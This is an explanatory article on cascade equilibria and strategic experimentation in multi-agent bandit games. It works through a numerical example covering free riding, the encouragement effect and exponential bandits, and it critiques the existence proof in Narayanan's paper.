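# Cascade equilibria: how agents who see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs come to abandon a risky option

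## The choice between a risky and a safe option

Cascade equilibria are outcomes of a game in which several agents repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one whose quality they do not know. Each agent sees what the others choose but not what they earn. For example, people who live near a new restaurant can see whether it is busy, and so whether other diners come back, but they rarely learn whether those diners enjoyed the meal. If a neighbour eats there twice and then goes back to her old place, the others can guess that she liked it less. Narayanan (2022) named these equilibria in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, which uses the restaurant example but leaves aside the few diners who post reviews.

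Economists treat such choices as bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each option is an arm, and choosing it once is a pull. In *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki describe the central trade-off as between exploration, trying the arms to find the best, and exploitation, playing the arm that currently looks best. An agent on her own bears any losses from exploring and keeps all the benefit. When there are several agents, what one learns may be useful to the rest, which raises the question of how much they explore and which of them do it.

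### The model

In each of infinitely many periods, n agents choose simultaneously between a safe arm, which pays 0, and a risky arm. The risky arm is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and its quality never changes. On each pull, a good arm pays a high amount with probability π (a success) and a low, negative amount otherwise (a failure). A bad arm always pays the low amount. A single success therefore proves that the arm is good, but a failure can come from either type of arm.

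*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012 working paper; journal version 2015) gives a restaurant example of this pattern. Two diners wonder about a new dish from a chef who is either good or very good. Only a very good chef ever cooks the dish almost perfectly, and even then only sometimes. One superb plate therefore shows that the chef is very good, while an average plate could come from either type.

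Luck is independent across agents and periods, so two agents pulling the same good arm at the same time can have different results. One agent's pull never changes what another can earn, so agents matter to each other only because they may learn from each other.

Let E1 be the mean payoff from one pull of a good arm and E0 the size of the loss from one pull of a bad arm, both positive. Agents discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff one period away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. Multiplying every total by 1−δ puts it in per-period units, so pulling a good arm forever is worth E1. Each agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives to the arm being good. In the basic case all agents have the same prior, but Narayanan also lets priors differ, provided that everyone knows everyone else's.

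The running example has two agents, a prior of 0.5, π = 0.2, δ = 0.9, and E1 = E0 = 1. These values fit a risky arm that yields 9 on a success and −1 on a failure, since a good arm then averages 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.

### What a failure teaches

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds, the probability that the arm is good divided by the probability that it is bad. In that form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of two likelihoods: how probable the observation is if the arm is good, and how probable it is if the arm is bad. A good arm fails with probability 1−π and a bad arm fails for certain, so each failure multiplies the odds by 1−π. Starting from a prior p, the odds after m failures are

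p/(1−p) × (1−π)^m.

In the running example, the odds that the arm is good start at 1 and shrink by a fifth with each failure, to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512, but no finite number of failures brings them to zero. Until there is a success, the odds depend only on how many failures the agent knows about, not on who had them or in what order. A single success makes the agent certain that the arm is good, because a bad arm cannot produce one.

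### When a lone agent stops

An agent who cared only about today would pull the risky arm whenever its expected payoff, pE1 − (1−p)E0, was above zero, which happens when her belief p is above E0/(E1+E0). In the running example this threshold equals the prior, 0.5, so she would have no reason to continue after a single failure. An agent who looks ahead has a further reason to pull, because she would learn from a success that she should use the arm forever.

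Her stopping point follows from one comparison. Suppose that her belief is p and that she is thinking of pulling once more and then quitting unless that pull succeeds. The pull itself is worth (1−δ)[pE1 − (1−p)E0]. With probability pπ it succeeds, and from the next period on she earns E1 per period, which is worth δE1 today. Quitting at once is worth 0. She is indifferent when

(1−δ)[pE1 − (1−p)E0] + δpπE1 = 0,

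and solving for p gives the single-agent cutoff:

p^a = (1−δ)E0 / [(1−δ)(E1+E0) + δπE1].

She needs to consider only one more pull, even though she could plan several, because failures only lower her belief. If she is below p^a, any plan to try a few more times ends with a pull at an even lower belief, which loses more than it gains on average. She does better to drop that last pull, then the one before it, and so on until none are left.

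With the numbers of the running example, p^a is 0.1/0.38, or about 0.263. The table follows a lone agent who has had only failures.

| Failures so far | Odds | Belief | Value of one last pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.390 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.339 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.291 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.247 | −0.006 |

She makes the fifth pull and stops when it fails. From the second pull onwards, she expects to lose money on the pull itself and continues only for what she might learn. If the arm is good, all five pulls fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so an agent who makes no mistakes still gives up on a good arm about one time in three.

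These figures depend heavily on patience. She would stop after one failure with δ at 0.5, and after fourteen with δ at 0.99.

### What a planner would have them do

The usual yardstick for a group is a planner who sees every payoff, tells each agent what to do and counts everyone's earnings equally. The same comparison applies, with one change. If one agent makes one last pull, the expected loss on that pull is what it was before, but a success now sends all n agents to a good arm for ever. Replacing π by nπ in the last term gives the planner's cutoff, which Narayanan writes p^e:

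p^e = (1−δ)E0 / [(1−δ)(E1+E0) + δnπE1].

For the two agents of the running example it is 0.1/0.56, about 0.179, well below the 0.263 at which either would stop alone.

This formula covers a single pull by a single agent, but the agents in the model choose simultaneously and may both pull at once. The second of two simultaneous pulls is worth less than the first, because it adds nothing if the first succeeds. Heidhues and colleagues work out the two-agent case in full. With the numbers used here, a planner who must have both agents pull or neither stops at a belief of about 0.191. A planner who can have just one agent pull wants the second to pull too only while the belief is above about 0.205, and Heidhues and colleagues prove that exactly one agent pulls in at most one period.

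The running example has no such period. After three periods and six failures the belief is 0.208, barely high enough for both agents to pull again, and after eight failures it is 0.144 and both stop. So the planner has each agent explore for four periods, one fewer than she would alone, but both agents base their decisions on eight pulls, compared with five for a lone agent. Narayanan points out more generally that the planner always wants at least as many pulls in total as a lone agent would make, but may want them finished in fewer periods.

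Exploring alone is worth about 0.199 per period to each agent, while following the planner is worth about 0.273. Knowing the arm's quality from the start would be worth 0.5.

In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) have two players move in turn instead of together, and write λ, g and c for π, E1 and E0. A lone agent's cutoff is the same in their model. Their planner faces the problem of a single agent who acts twice as often, with discount factor √δ. At the values used here, the planner would stop after seven failures. They also identify a lower bound on all the cutoffs, (1−δ)E0 / [(1−δ)(E1+E0) + δE1]. At a belief below this bound, a pull would not be worth making even if it guaranteed that the agent would know the arm's quality from the next period on. The bound is 1/11 in the running example, and it takes eleven failures to reach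 it.

### Who sees what

How far the agents fall short of the planner depends on what they can observe. If every pull and its result are public, agents with the same prior always share the same belief. When both agents have pulled once and failed, each counts two failures and believes the arm is good with probability 0.39. Each agent can learn from the others' results, so each would like somebody else to bear the losses, which is the problem of free riding.

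If nothing is public, each agent applies the cutoff p^a, stops after five failures, and doesn't benefit from the other's success. Together they make up to ten pulls, more than the planner would want, but benefit less from them because each agent knows about only her own five.

Cascade equilibria belong to the case in between, where actions are public but payoffs are private. After one failed pull each, an agent counts only her own failure and puts the probability at 0.444. She learns nothing about the other agent's result from seeing that first pull, because the other agent chose to pull before knowing the result. Later moves can reveal more. Suppose that both agents have pulled four times and failed each time, so that each holds the belief 0.291 and would pull again on her own evidence. If one of them switches to the safe arm, the other can infer four more failures, because nobody who had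 had a success would switch. The remaining agent's belief then drops to 0.144, below both p^a and the planner's cutoff, and she stops too.

What an agent should infer when the other keeps pulling depends on what the agents expect of each other. If the other would have carried on even after four failures, she learns nothing. If the other would have stopped, then carrying on proves a success, and her belief that the risky option is good goes to 1. The survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) judged this version of the problem "largely unsolved", and Renault and colleagues repeated that judgement ten years later. The survey also covers the reverse arrangement, in which agents see results but not actions, as co-authors see each other's drafts but not the hours behind them. Economists understand that game better.

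### Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium

A strategy in such a game specifies a move, or a probability for each move, after every history the agent could face. Her history consists of all the actions so far and her own payoffs. "Pull until the fifth failure" is not a complete strategy, because it doesn't specify what the agent does if the other agent quits after two periods or keeps pulling longer than she should. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs.

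Nash equilibrium restricts too weakly what agents plan to do in situations that never arise. A move is on the path if the agents expect it in equilibrium, and off the path otherwise. The agents' planned response to an off-path move can determine whether anyone is tempted to make it, so the response should be one they would actually want to carry out. In this game, what they want to do depends on their beliefs about the arm, and Bayes' rule does not determine those beliefs after a move that everyone gave probability zero.

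Game theorists therefore make beliefs part of the equilibrium. *Lecture 2* of Wolitzky's notes for an MIT course (2024) defines a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium by two conditions. Each agent's strategy must be the best she can do after every history, given her beliefs and the others' strategies, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path. Off that path, the definition allows any belief. Wolitzky thinks this is often too permissive, partly because it lets an agent signal something she does not know.

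That complaint applies to the bandit game. Suppose that in equilibrium both agents pull the risky arm in the first period, but one of them deviates and chooses the safe arm. Under the weak definition, the other agent may conclude that the risky arm is certainly good and pull it forever. This deters the deviation, because the deviator can learn nothing from watching someone who pulls regardless of her results. But the deviator had never pulled the risky arm, so her choice could not have been based on any private information about it.

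Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced the stricter standard in *Sequential Equilibria*. In a sequential equilibrium, as Wolitzky explains, every off-path belief must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if all agents made every possible move by accident with some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. Before an agent has pulled the risky arm, her accidental moves cannot depend on its quality, so an accidental move to the safe arm in the first period does not change the other agent's belief. Kreps and Wilson designed their concept for finite games, but Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, note that it extends readily to games without a last period.

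Several other definitions lie between the weak and the sequential ones. Heidhues and colleagues use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium and add the rule that beliefs may not change in response to a move that cannot contain new information. This rule excludes the first-period example. Renault and colleagues start from sequential equilibrium and restrict beliefs further. Narayanan defines cascade equilibria with the weak version.

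## Exploring together when everyone sees the payoffs

When every payoff is public, the result of a pull is a public good, because all the agents can use it and the one who pulled cannot make the others compensate it for any loss. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the two-armed bandit problem from one agent to many and pointed out the free-rider problem that results.

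The running example shows how strong the temptation to free ride can be. Suppose the two agents have made four pulls in total and all have failed, so both believe the arm is good with probability 0.291. One more failure would lower that probability to 0.247, below the single-agent cutoff of 0.263, and neither agent would explore after that. The table shows the value of each choice to an agent at this point, in the same per-period units as before.

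| | The other agent pulls | The other agent plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| She pulls | 0.05226 | 0.01042 |
| She plays safe | 0.05230 | 0 now, and the same choice next period |

An agent gains from making the fifth pull if the other agent won't. But it gains five times as much by watching the other agent make the pull, because it gets the same information and avoids an expected loss of 0.042. Pulling as well is very slightly worse than watching.

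Renault and colleagues describe the same temptation in their game, where two players take turns. Suppose that a pull loses money on average and that one more failure would end all exploration. If the first player plays safe, the second player has the same belief and makes the pull for her. So the two players cannot both follow the rule of pulling whenever the belief is above the cutoff.

Free riding can also delay exploration. Heidhues and colleagues note that, just above the cutoff, the agents may fight a war of attrition over who makes the final pull. Suppose both agents in the running example follow the same rule, which depends only on their shared belief. After four failures, each pulls with a probability of about 0.028 per period, so they wait about eighteen periods on average for the fifth pull.

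### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris also found an opposing force, the encouragement effect, in which an agent explores more today because this leads others to explore more later. In their model, time is continuous and the risky arm's payoffs follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that drifts upwards faster if the arm is good. Good and bad news therefore arrive continually in tiny amounts. If one agent's exploration brings good news, the shared belief that the arm is good rises and the others explore more, which gives her further information she did not have to produce herself.

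She benefits because the others' information reaches her sooner, so the encouragement effect depends on impatience. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady (2020) studied players who do not discount the future and found free riding but no encouragement.

Both studies look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's action depends only on the current shared belief and is a best response at every belief. Bolton and Harris showed that their game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019; journal version 2022) shows both forces in a five-player example where payoffs combine Brownian noise with occasional lump sums. A lone player would stop exploring at a belief of about 0.45, and a planner would stop at 0.27. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium the players stop at 0.40, so encouragement closes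 somewhat more than a quarter of the gap. Free riding also makes them explore at less than full effort once the belief falls below 0.53, well before they stop.

### Exponential bandits

In the model behind cascade equilibria, by contrast, the only good news is a success, which proves that the risky option is good. Until one arrives, the belief that it is good can only fall. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) analysed the continuous-time version in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (journal version 2005). Their examples include health authorities trying out a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site.

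Each of N players has one unit of effort at every moment and can divide it between the two arms. A good risky arm pays lump sums at random times, at a rate λ when a player gives it her full effort, and a bad one pays nothing. The waiting time for the first lump sum is exponentially distributed, which gives the model its name. With r as the discount rate and the safe payoff set to 0, the planner's cutoff is

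rE0 / [r(E1+E0) + NλE1].

This is the planner's formula from the discrete model, with r in place of 1−δ and λ in place of δπ. Setting N to 1 gives the single-agent cutoff.

Keller and colleagues separate the amount of exploration from its intensity. The amount is the total effort the players put into the risky arm before they give up, and it depends only on their starting and stopping beliefs. Intensity is the effort they put in at any one moment. A planner would have everyone explore at full effort until their belief falls to the planner's cutoff, and then stop.

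No Markov perfect equilibrium achieves the planner's outcome. As the belief approaches the planner's cutoff, each player's benefit from a little more exploration shrinks towards one Nth of the expected payoff the explorer gives up. That is enough for a planner, who adds up the benefits to all N players, but the player who explores bears the whole loss herself, so she would rather stop earlier.

The game has a unique symmetric Markov equilibrium, which divides beliefs into three ranges. At high beliefs, everyone explores at full effort. Below the single-agent cutoff, everyone plays safe. In between, each player splits her effort between the arms, and the share she gives to the risky arm falls gradually from one to zero as beliefs fall. A player splits her effort only if she is indifferent between the arms, so the others must explore just enough to make her so.

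The stopping belief is the same for any number of players, so a hundred players explore no more in total than one would. Larger groups may even explore more slowly. In the middle range, each player's share is proportional to 1/(N−1), so at a belief where groups of two and of ten would both split their effort, the ten together explore at only five-ninths the rate of the two.

The encouragement effect is absent, and Keller and colleagues explain why. Encouragement requires that a player's exploration makes others more likely to explore later, and that their later exploration is useful to her. Here she can make the others more optimistic only by having a success. But a success tells her everything she needs to know about the arm, so she has nothing to learn from what they do next. (Hidden payoffs open another route, because others may mistake continued pulling for a sign of success.)

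Players can do better than in the symmetric equilibrium by taking turns. Keller and colleagues construct equilibria in which each player always gives her full effort to one arm, and over a range of beliefs some players explore while others free ride. With two players, no equilibrium has one player drop out early and leave the rest of the exploring to the other. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), an earlier draft with the same title, explains why. The player who will have to explore last has no reason to hurry toward that phase, so she prefers to play safe before it. Her opponent, who will free ride during the last phase, is willing to explore now to bring it closer, so the two must swap roles at least once.

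If the players switch roles only finitely many times, one of them is the last to explore, and she stops at the single-agent cutoff. All these equilibria therefore involve the same amount of exploration, but they differ in how fast the players explore. The players do better on average when they share the work more evenly, because they can then explore at a high intensity for longer.

Keller and colleagues also found equilibria in which the players swap infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, so nobody has a last turn. These can take the belief almost down to the planner's cutoff, though too slowly. These equilibria depend on continuous time, and Hörner and colleagues note that they have no equivalent when time comes in separate periods.

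### Why exploration stops where a lone agent would stop

In discrete time, Heidhues and colleagues proved a stronger result that does not rely on Markov strategies. Let K be the number of failed pulls after which a lone agent would stop. In any Nash equilibrium of the two-player game with public payoffs, the players together make K or K+1 pulls if all of them fail. (They may make K−1 if the belief happens to land exactly on the cutoff.)

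Nobody explores once beliefs fall below the planner's cutoff, because further exploration would give the players a negative payoff on average, so at least one of them would do better to play safe forever. If the players do not randomise, they can therefore explore without a success in only finitely many periods, so there must be a last such period.

If an agent pulls in that last period and fails, nobody will explore again. If she succeeds, she no longer needs anyone else's results. She therefore faces the same choice as a lone agent, and pulls only if the belief is at least p^a. Both agents may pull in the last period, so the total can reach K+1, but this requires a somewhat higher belief because each pull is worth less when the other agent is pulling too.

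Exploration also cannot end for good while the belief is above p^a. If it did, each agent would expect no more help from the other, and a lone agent with that belief would pull.

The proof also covers agents who randomise. If an agent is willing to pull when the belief is below p^a, she must expect some valuable exploration to follow even if the pull fails. The same is true of whoever explores next, and so on, until the belief falls below the planner's cutoff, where nobody explores. So the first pull cannot be part of an equilibrium either.

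In the published version, Heidhues and colleagues show that exploration stops at the same belief even with mediated communication, in which a neutral go-between passes messages and recommendations to the players. Everyone already sees every result, so the go-between has nothing new to tell them about the arm. Its recommendations can settle whose turn it is without making the last pull worth more to the agent who makes it.

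Renault and colleagues show that when the players take turns, they pull a bad arm exactly K times in every Nash equilibrium, apart from the same exceptional priors. The timing of these pulls can still vary between equilibria, which can change the players' payoffs.

In the running example K is 5, so the two agents make about five pulls in total, not five each. After four failures, pulling alongside the other agent is slightly worse than watching her, so a sixth pull is possible only if the agents randomise and both happen to pull.

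If the arm is good, the planner's eight pulls would all fail with probability 0.17, compared with 0.33 for five pulls. So two agents who share all their results are as likely to abandon a good arm as one agent alone.

### Threats that can restore efficiency

In a Markov equilibrium, players cannot punish a free rider, because their actions depend only on the belief and not on who did what. Hörner and colleagues removed this restriction and found that free riding need not prevent the efficient outcome. They say their best equilibria have a flavour of "grim trigger", the repeated-game strategy of ending cooperation for good once somebody breaks it. If a player switches to the safe arm too early, the others stop exploring as well. Play may return to normal later, but the threat can be almost as harsh as a permanent stop.

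If the player who switched would then also prefer to stop, her one skipped pull ends all exploration. Before skipping it, she therefore has to weigh the payoff she expects to give up by pulling against the information from everyone's pulls, which is the same comparison a planner makes.

The threat can weaken because the others are still exploring in the period when she switches, and they may get good news. If the news makes her optimistic enough to explore on her own, stopping is no longer her best response. The others may also become too optimistic to carry out the threat.

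Hörner and colleagues therefore arrive at a condition that depends on the type of news. They prove it in the limit as the periods become very short:

- If the Brownian part of the payoffs carries information about the arm, efficiency is always possible. Good news is then frequent but moves the belief only slightly, so near the planner's cutoff the belief stays where a lone player would play safe.
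- If all news comes from lump sums, efficiency is possible exactly when one lump sum, arriving at the planner's cutoff, lifts the belief no higher than the single-agent cutoff.

In another example, five players receive only lump sums, which arrive at rate 1 from a good arm and 0.2 from a bad one. The planner's cutoff is 0.270. A lump sum at that cutoff raises the belief to about 0.65, well above the single-agent cutoff of 0.455, so the condition fails. Threats still help a little. In the best equilibrium, players keep exploring until the belief falls to 0.399, while in the symmetric Markov equilibrium they stop at 0.450.

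When a bad arm never succeeds, as in the model behind cascade equilibria, one success raises the belief that the arm is good to 1. Everyone then pulls it forever, whatever anyone did before, so no threat can keep exploration going below the single-agent cutoff. Hörner and colleagues find the same limit as Heidhues and colleagues in this case. Threats can still make exploration faster. With very short periods, all players can explore at full intensity until the belief is close to that cutoff.

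Something similar is possible in the running example, although its periods are not short. In one equilibrium both agents pull in each of the first two periods, and if all four pulls fail, one of them makes a fifth. An agent who skips a pull has to make the last ones by herself, which deters her. This equilibrium is worth about 0.245 per period to the agent who makes the fifth pull and 0.269 to the other. An agent alone would get 0.199, and the planner would give each agent 0.273. The two agents therefore get nearly four-fifths of the possible gain from working together, even though they stop three pulls too early.

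## Cascade equilibria: definition, course of play and existence

When payoffs are hidden, an agent can learn about the others' results only from their choices. In what Narayanan calls cascade equilibria, all agents explore until a date fixed in advance, when those who have had only failures switch to the safe arm. Their choices therefore reveal nothing before that date, and then reveal all at once which agents have had a success.

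### The definition

In a cascade equilibrium each agent i has a stopping date τ_i, which everyone knows. Play then follows three rules:

1. Agent i pulls the risky arm in every period before τ_i, whatever her results.
2. Once all agents with earlier stopping dates have switched to the safe arm, agent i switches at τ_i if all her pulls have failed. If any pull has succeeded, she continues.
3. If an agent does not switch at her stopping date, everyone pulls the risky arm forever from the next period on.

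Narayanan also requires these moves to be part of a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. (Some of the proofs use τ for the date of the last pull, which is one period earlier. Here it is always the date of the switch.)

Under these rules, an agent pulls the risky arm before the stopping date whatever her results, so the others learn nothing from seeing her do it. If she pulls it at the stopping date, they know she has had a success, so everyone uses the risky arm forever after.

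A switch reveals that all the agent's pulls have failed, which can set off further switches. Suppose that in the running example one agent's stopping date is 3. When she switches, she reveals two failures. If the other agent has had three failures of her own by the end of that period, she now knows of five and believes that the arm is good with probability 0.247. She stops at date 4, after three pulls, although alone she would have made five. (In herding models, "information cascade" means something else, a state in which people's actions no longer depend on their private information.)

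All three rules concern moves on the path and do not specify what the agents would think or do if somebody switched before her date. Narayanan left this open on purpose, to focus on outcomes rather than the strategies that produce them. Many strategies can therefore lead to the same cascade outcome. But whether the agents are willing to follow the rules depends on how the others would react to an early switch, so a proof of existence has to specify that reaction.

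### The course of play in the running example

Each agent in the running example would make five pulls if she were alone, so we set both stopping dates to 6. For five periods each agent sees the other pull and learns nothing from it. If all five of her own pulls fail, her belief falls to 0.247, as it would alone.

At date 6 an agent with five failures switches to the safe arm and sees what the other agent does in the same period. She assigns probability 0.166 to seeing a pull. If she sees one, the other agent must have had a success, and her belief jumps to 1. If she sees a switch, she learns that the other agent also had five failures, and her belief drops to 0.097. The table shows the probability, at the start of the game, of each course of play.

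| State of the arm and results by date 6 | Probability | Moves at date 6 | Moves from date 7 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad arm | 0.500 | Both switch | Both play safe |
| Good arm, no success | 0.054 | Both switch | Both play safe |
| Good arm, one agent has succeeded | 0.220 | One switches, one pulls | Both pull |
| Good arm, both have succeeded | 0.226 | Both pull | Both pull |

In the third case, the unlucky agent spends one period at the safe arm because she learns of the other agent's success only by watching that agent at date 6.

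This course of play is worth 0.257 per period to each agent, compared with about 0.2 for exploring alone. The whole gain comes from date 6, when an agent who has had no success learns the results of five pulls she did not make herself.

### Equilibria that are not cascades

The game has other equilibria, of which Narayanan mentions two kinds. In one, the agents coordinate on switching back and forth, so that each releases news of her own results early in return for early news of the others'. They can then match their choice to the arm's quality sooner, but they may also become pessimistic sooner and explore less. In the other, agents randomise on the equilibrium path. They may move from the risky arm to the safe arm and back without learning anything in between, which Narayanan thinks people are unlikely to do in practice.

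Narayanan suspects that cascade equilibria do better than the alternatives because they delay the release of information, but leaves the proof to future work. The running example suggests that the delay also has drawbacks. When all payoffs were public, the two agents could reach an equilibrium that gave one 0.245 and the other 0.269, an average of 0.257. The cascade outcome gives the same average. If every pull fails, the agents make ten pulls instead of five, but they can't learn from each other until date 6.

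Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, prove some properties that all equilibria share. In their model, two players see each other's choices but not each other's rewards, and each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The running example fits this model if we rescale its payoffs of −1 and 9 to 0 and 1. A good arm then pays off with probability 0.2, a bad arm never does, and the safe arm is as valuable as one that pays off with probability 0.1.

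If each player cares only about her own reward, and the prior assigns probability zero to the two arms being equally good, both players eventually settle on the same arm with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium. So a herd forms in any equilibrium of the running example, with or without stopping dates. The result can fail if the players care about the sum of their rewards. Brânzei and Peres give an example in which both players know that the risky arm is better, yet Bob returns to the safe arm every k rounds forever because Alice would punish any deviation by playing safe for good.

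They also show that if a lone player would want to explore, at least one of the two players explores in every Nash equilibrium, and the probability that neither has yet explored falls exponentially over time. For a range of safe payoffs just below the point at which a lone player would refuse to explore, each player does strictly better than alone in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In that range the two players cannot always make identical choices, because then neither would learn anything from the other. In a cascade equilibrium, too, the agents' choices diverge when only one of them has had a success by the stopping date.

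Brânzei and Peres note that perfect Bayesian equilibria always exist in this kind of game. Showing that some of them are cascades requires a proof.

### The existence argument

The proof of Narayanan's first proposition, which concerns agents with a common prior, describes one set of strategies. Each agent pulls the risky arm as long as her belief is at least the single-agent cutoff p^a, and plays safe while it is below. An agent who becomes certain that the arm is good pulls it forever. Since all agents start from the same prior and at first count only their own failures, they all have the same stopping date.

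The agents draw two inferences from each other's moves:

- If an agent switches from the risky arm to the safe arm at any time, the others conclude that all her pulls have failed.
- If an agent pulls when her belief could only be 1 or below p^a, the others conclude that it is 1, and they pull forever.

Narayanan uses the one-shot deviation principle to show that nobody wants to depart from these strategies. In a game with discounting, a strategy is the best an agent can do at every point if she can never gain by changing a single move and then returning to the strategy. The proof covers three cases, depending on the agent's belief.

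When her belief is below p^a, her strategy is to play safe. If she pulls anyway, the others wrongly infer that she has had a success and pull forever, so she learns nothing from their later moves. She can then learn only from her own pulls, and a lone agent with her belief would stop.

**Her belief is above p^a, but one more failure would take it below.** This is the last pull before the stopping date. Narayanan argues that without a success she will play safe from the next period on, whatever she does now, so the others' behaviour would make no difference to her choice. She would face what the proof calls "single agent incentives" and would pull, because her belief is above p^a.

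**Her belief is high enough to survive another failure.** Here she may be tempted to pause, since the others would read a pause as failure and might reveal their own results by reacting to it. Narayanan compares the expected payoff of the pull with the most that she could possibly gain from pausing, and concludes that she pulls if

E1/E0 ≥ (1−π) / [δ + π − (1−π)(1 + δπ/(1−δ))].

Narayanan interprets this condition as a trade-off. The left side measures the payoff from a good arm relative to the loss from a bad one. The right side is meant to be a threshold that is low when π is high and δ is low. A high π makes the agent's own pulls more informative, and a low δ makes her care less about what she could learn from the others, because that information always comes later. The condition is sufficient, but Narayanan does not claim that it is necessary.

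### The payoff ratio cancels

The printed condition does not follow from the comparison in the proof. In that comparison, the advantage of pulling over pausing is at least

(1−δ)[pE1 − (1−p)E0] − δ²pE1.

The first term is what the agent expects to earn from the pull itself. The second is the most she could gain from pausing. This gain is discounted twice because, at best, a pause now would lead the others to reveal the arm's quality in the next period, and she could act on it in the period after that.

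This expression, divided by p, is smallest at the lowest belief that the third case covers, where one more failure would bring her exactly to p^a. The odds at that belief are the odds at p^a divided by 1−π. From the formula for the single-agent cutoff, the odds at p^a are

(1−δ)E0 / [(1−δ+δπ)E1].

At the lowest belief, therefore,

E0(1−p)/p = E1(1−π)(1−δ+δπ)/(1−δ).

Substituting this into the comparison leaves E1 as a factor of every term and removes E0 altogether. After dividing by E1, the agent pulls if

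(1−δ) − (1−π)(1−δ+δπ) − δ² ≥ 0,

which simplifies to

π(1−2δ+δπ) ≥ δ².

The condition does not depend on the ratio E1/E0. A better payoff ratio makes agents willing to explore at lower beliefs, but the condition has to hold at the lowest of those beliefs, where the loss an agent will accept is always the same share of what she might gain.

In the running example, the printed condition holds but the corrected one fails. The denominator of the printed condition is −1.14, so its right side is about −0.70, which any positive payoff ratio exceeds. With π at 0.2, the denominator is negative for every discount factor, so the printed condition would hold however patient the agents were. In the corrected condition, the left side is −0.124 and the right side is 0.81, so it fails.

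The corrected condition holds only for impatient agents. δ can be at most about 0.30 when π is 0.2, and at most about 0.62 even as π approaches 1. With δ at 0.3, a lone agent in the running example would stop after a single failure. The left side is positive only if every pull before the last one makes money on average, so the condition excludes most of the situations in which exploration is a real sacrifice.

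Narayanan's paper is still listed as a working paper with no later version, so no correction has been published. The failure of a sufficient condition does not show that the strategies fail, so the strategies have to be checked directly.

### The last pull when the other agent is about to reveal her results

The more serious problem is that, for the last pull, Narayanan treats the agent as if she were alone. Suppose she has had four failures in the running example. It is date 5 and her belief is 0.291. A lone agent would gain 0.010 from a fifth pull, net of its cost.

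But the other agent will reveal five results at date 6, whatever the first agent does at date 5. If the arm is good, there is a 67% chance that at least one of those pulls has succeeded. So a success on the first agent's own fifth pull would usually give her information that she was about to get from the other agent anyway.

If she makes the pull, her payoff has three parts:

- She loses 0.042 on average on the pull itself.
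- The chance that it succeeds, so that she can use the arm from date 6 on, is worth 0.052.
- If it fails, she plays safe at date 6 and may see the other agent pull. The chance to join her from date 7 on is worth 0.127.

These add up to 0.137. If instead she plays safe at dates 5 and 6 and joins the other agent at date 7 if that agent is still pulling, she gets 0.158. So she prefers to wait, and the strategies in the proof are not an equilibrium in the running example.

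This is easy to overlook when checking one move at a time. After pausing at date 5 her belief is still 0.291, which is above p^a, so under her strategy she pulls at date 6. Pausing once and then pulling is worth 0.136, slightly less than 0.137, so that single change does not benefit her. The flaw is at date 6, where she does better to play safe again because the other agent is revealing her results in that period. The proof assumes that she would play safe then, but the strategy it describes has her pull.

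The other agent's coming disclosure lowers the value of a success. Suppose that both agents plan to make k pulls. A success on the last one is worth δπpE1 to a lone agent before the pull is made. With another agent about to reveal k results, this shrinks by the factor

1 − δ[1 − (1−π)^k].

In the running example, the factor is about 0.39 for k = 5. The table compares the value of the last pull for different plans, assuming that the agents read an early switch as a sign of failure.

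| Pulls planned by each agent | Belief before the last pull | Value of the last pull to a lone agent | Value compared with waiting for the other's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.069 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.029 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.010 | −0.021 |

Under this interpretation of an early switch, the last pull is worth making only if each agent plans at most three pulls. Waiting is more attractive in larger groups, because more results are about to come out. If ten agents had each planned five pulls, the fifth pull would give an agent 0.199, while waiting would give her 0.235.

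Renault and colleagues analyse the same effect in their game, where the players take turns. Suppose that the other player has just pulled n times in a row and is about to switch unless she has had a success. One more pull is then worth making only if the belief is at least

(1−δ)E0 / [(1−δ)(E1+E0) + δπ(1−π)^n E1].

When n is 0, there is nothing to wait for and the formula gives the single-agent cutoff. As n grows, the other player's next move reveals more about the arm and one's own pull adds less, so the cutoff rises towards E0/(E1+E0), the belief at which a pull breaks even on its immediate expected payoff. In the running example, the cutoff is 0.386 after five pulls by the other player, well above the belief of 0.291 that an agent holds after four failures.

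An agent may also want to pause before the last pull, because switching early can bring the disclosure forward. Suppose she pauses at date 4, after three failures. The other agent concludes that those three pulls failed. She then switches at date 5 if her own four pulls have also failed, which makes seven failures in all, and continues if she has had a success. The agent who paused therefore learns the other's results a period earlier than planned, without making two more pulls. Pausing is worth 0.162 to her, compared with 0.144 for following the plan.

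Greater impatience does not remove the problem entirely. With π at 0.2, δ at 0.3 and equal stakes, the corrected condition holds and the single-agent cutoff is 0.4795. But an agent who expects to see another's result in the next period will pull only if her belief is at least 0.4806, so the strategies fail for priors between these two values. The gap is tiny because agents this impatient put little value on later information.

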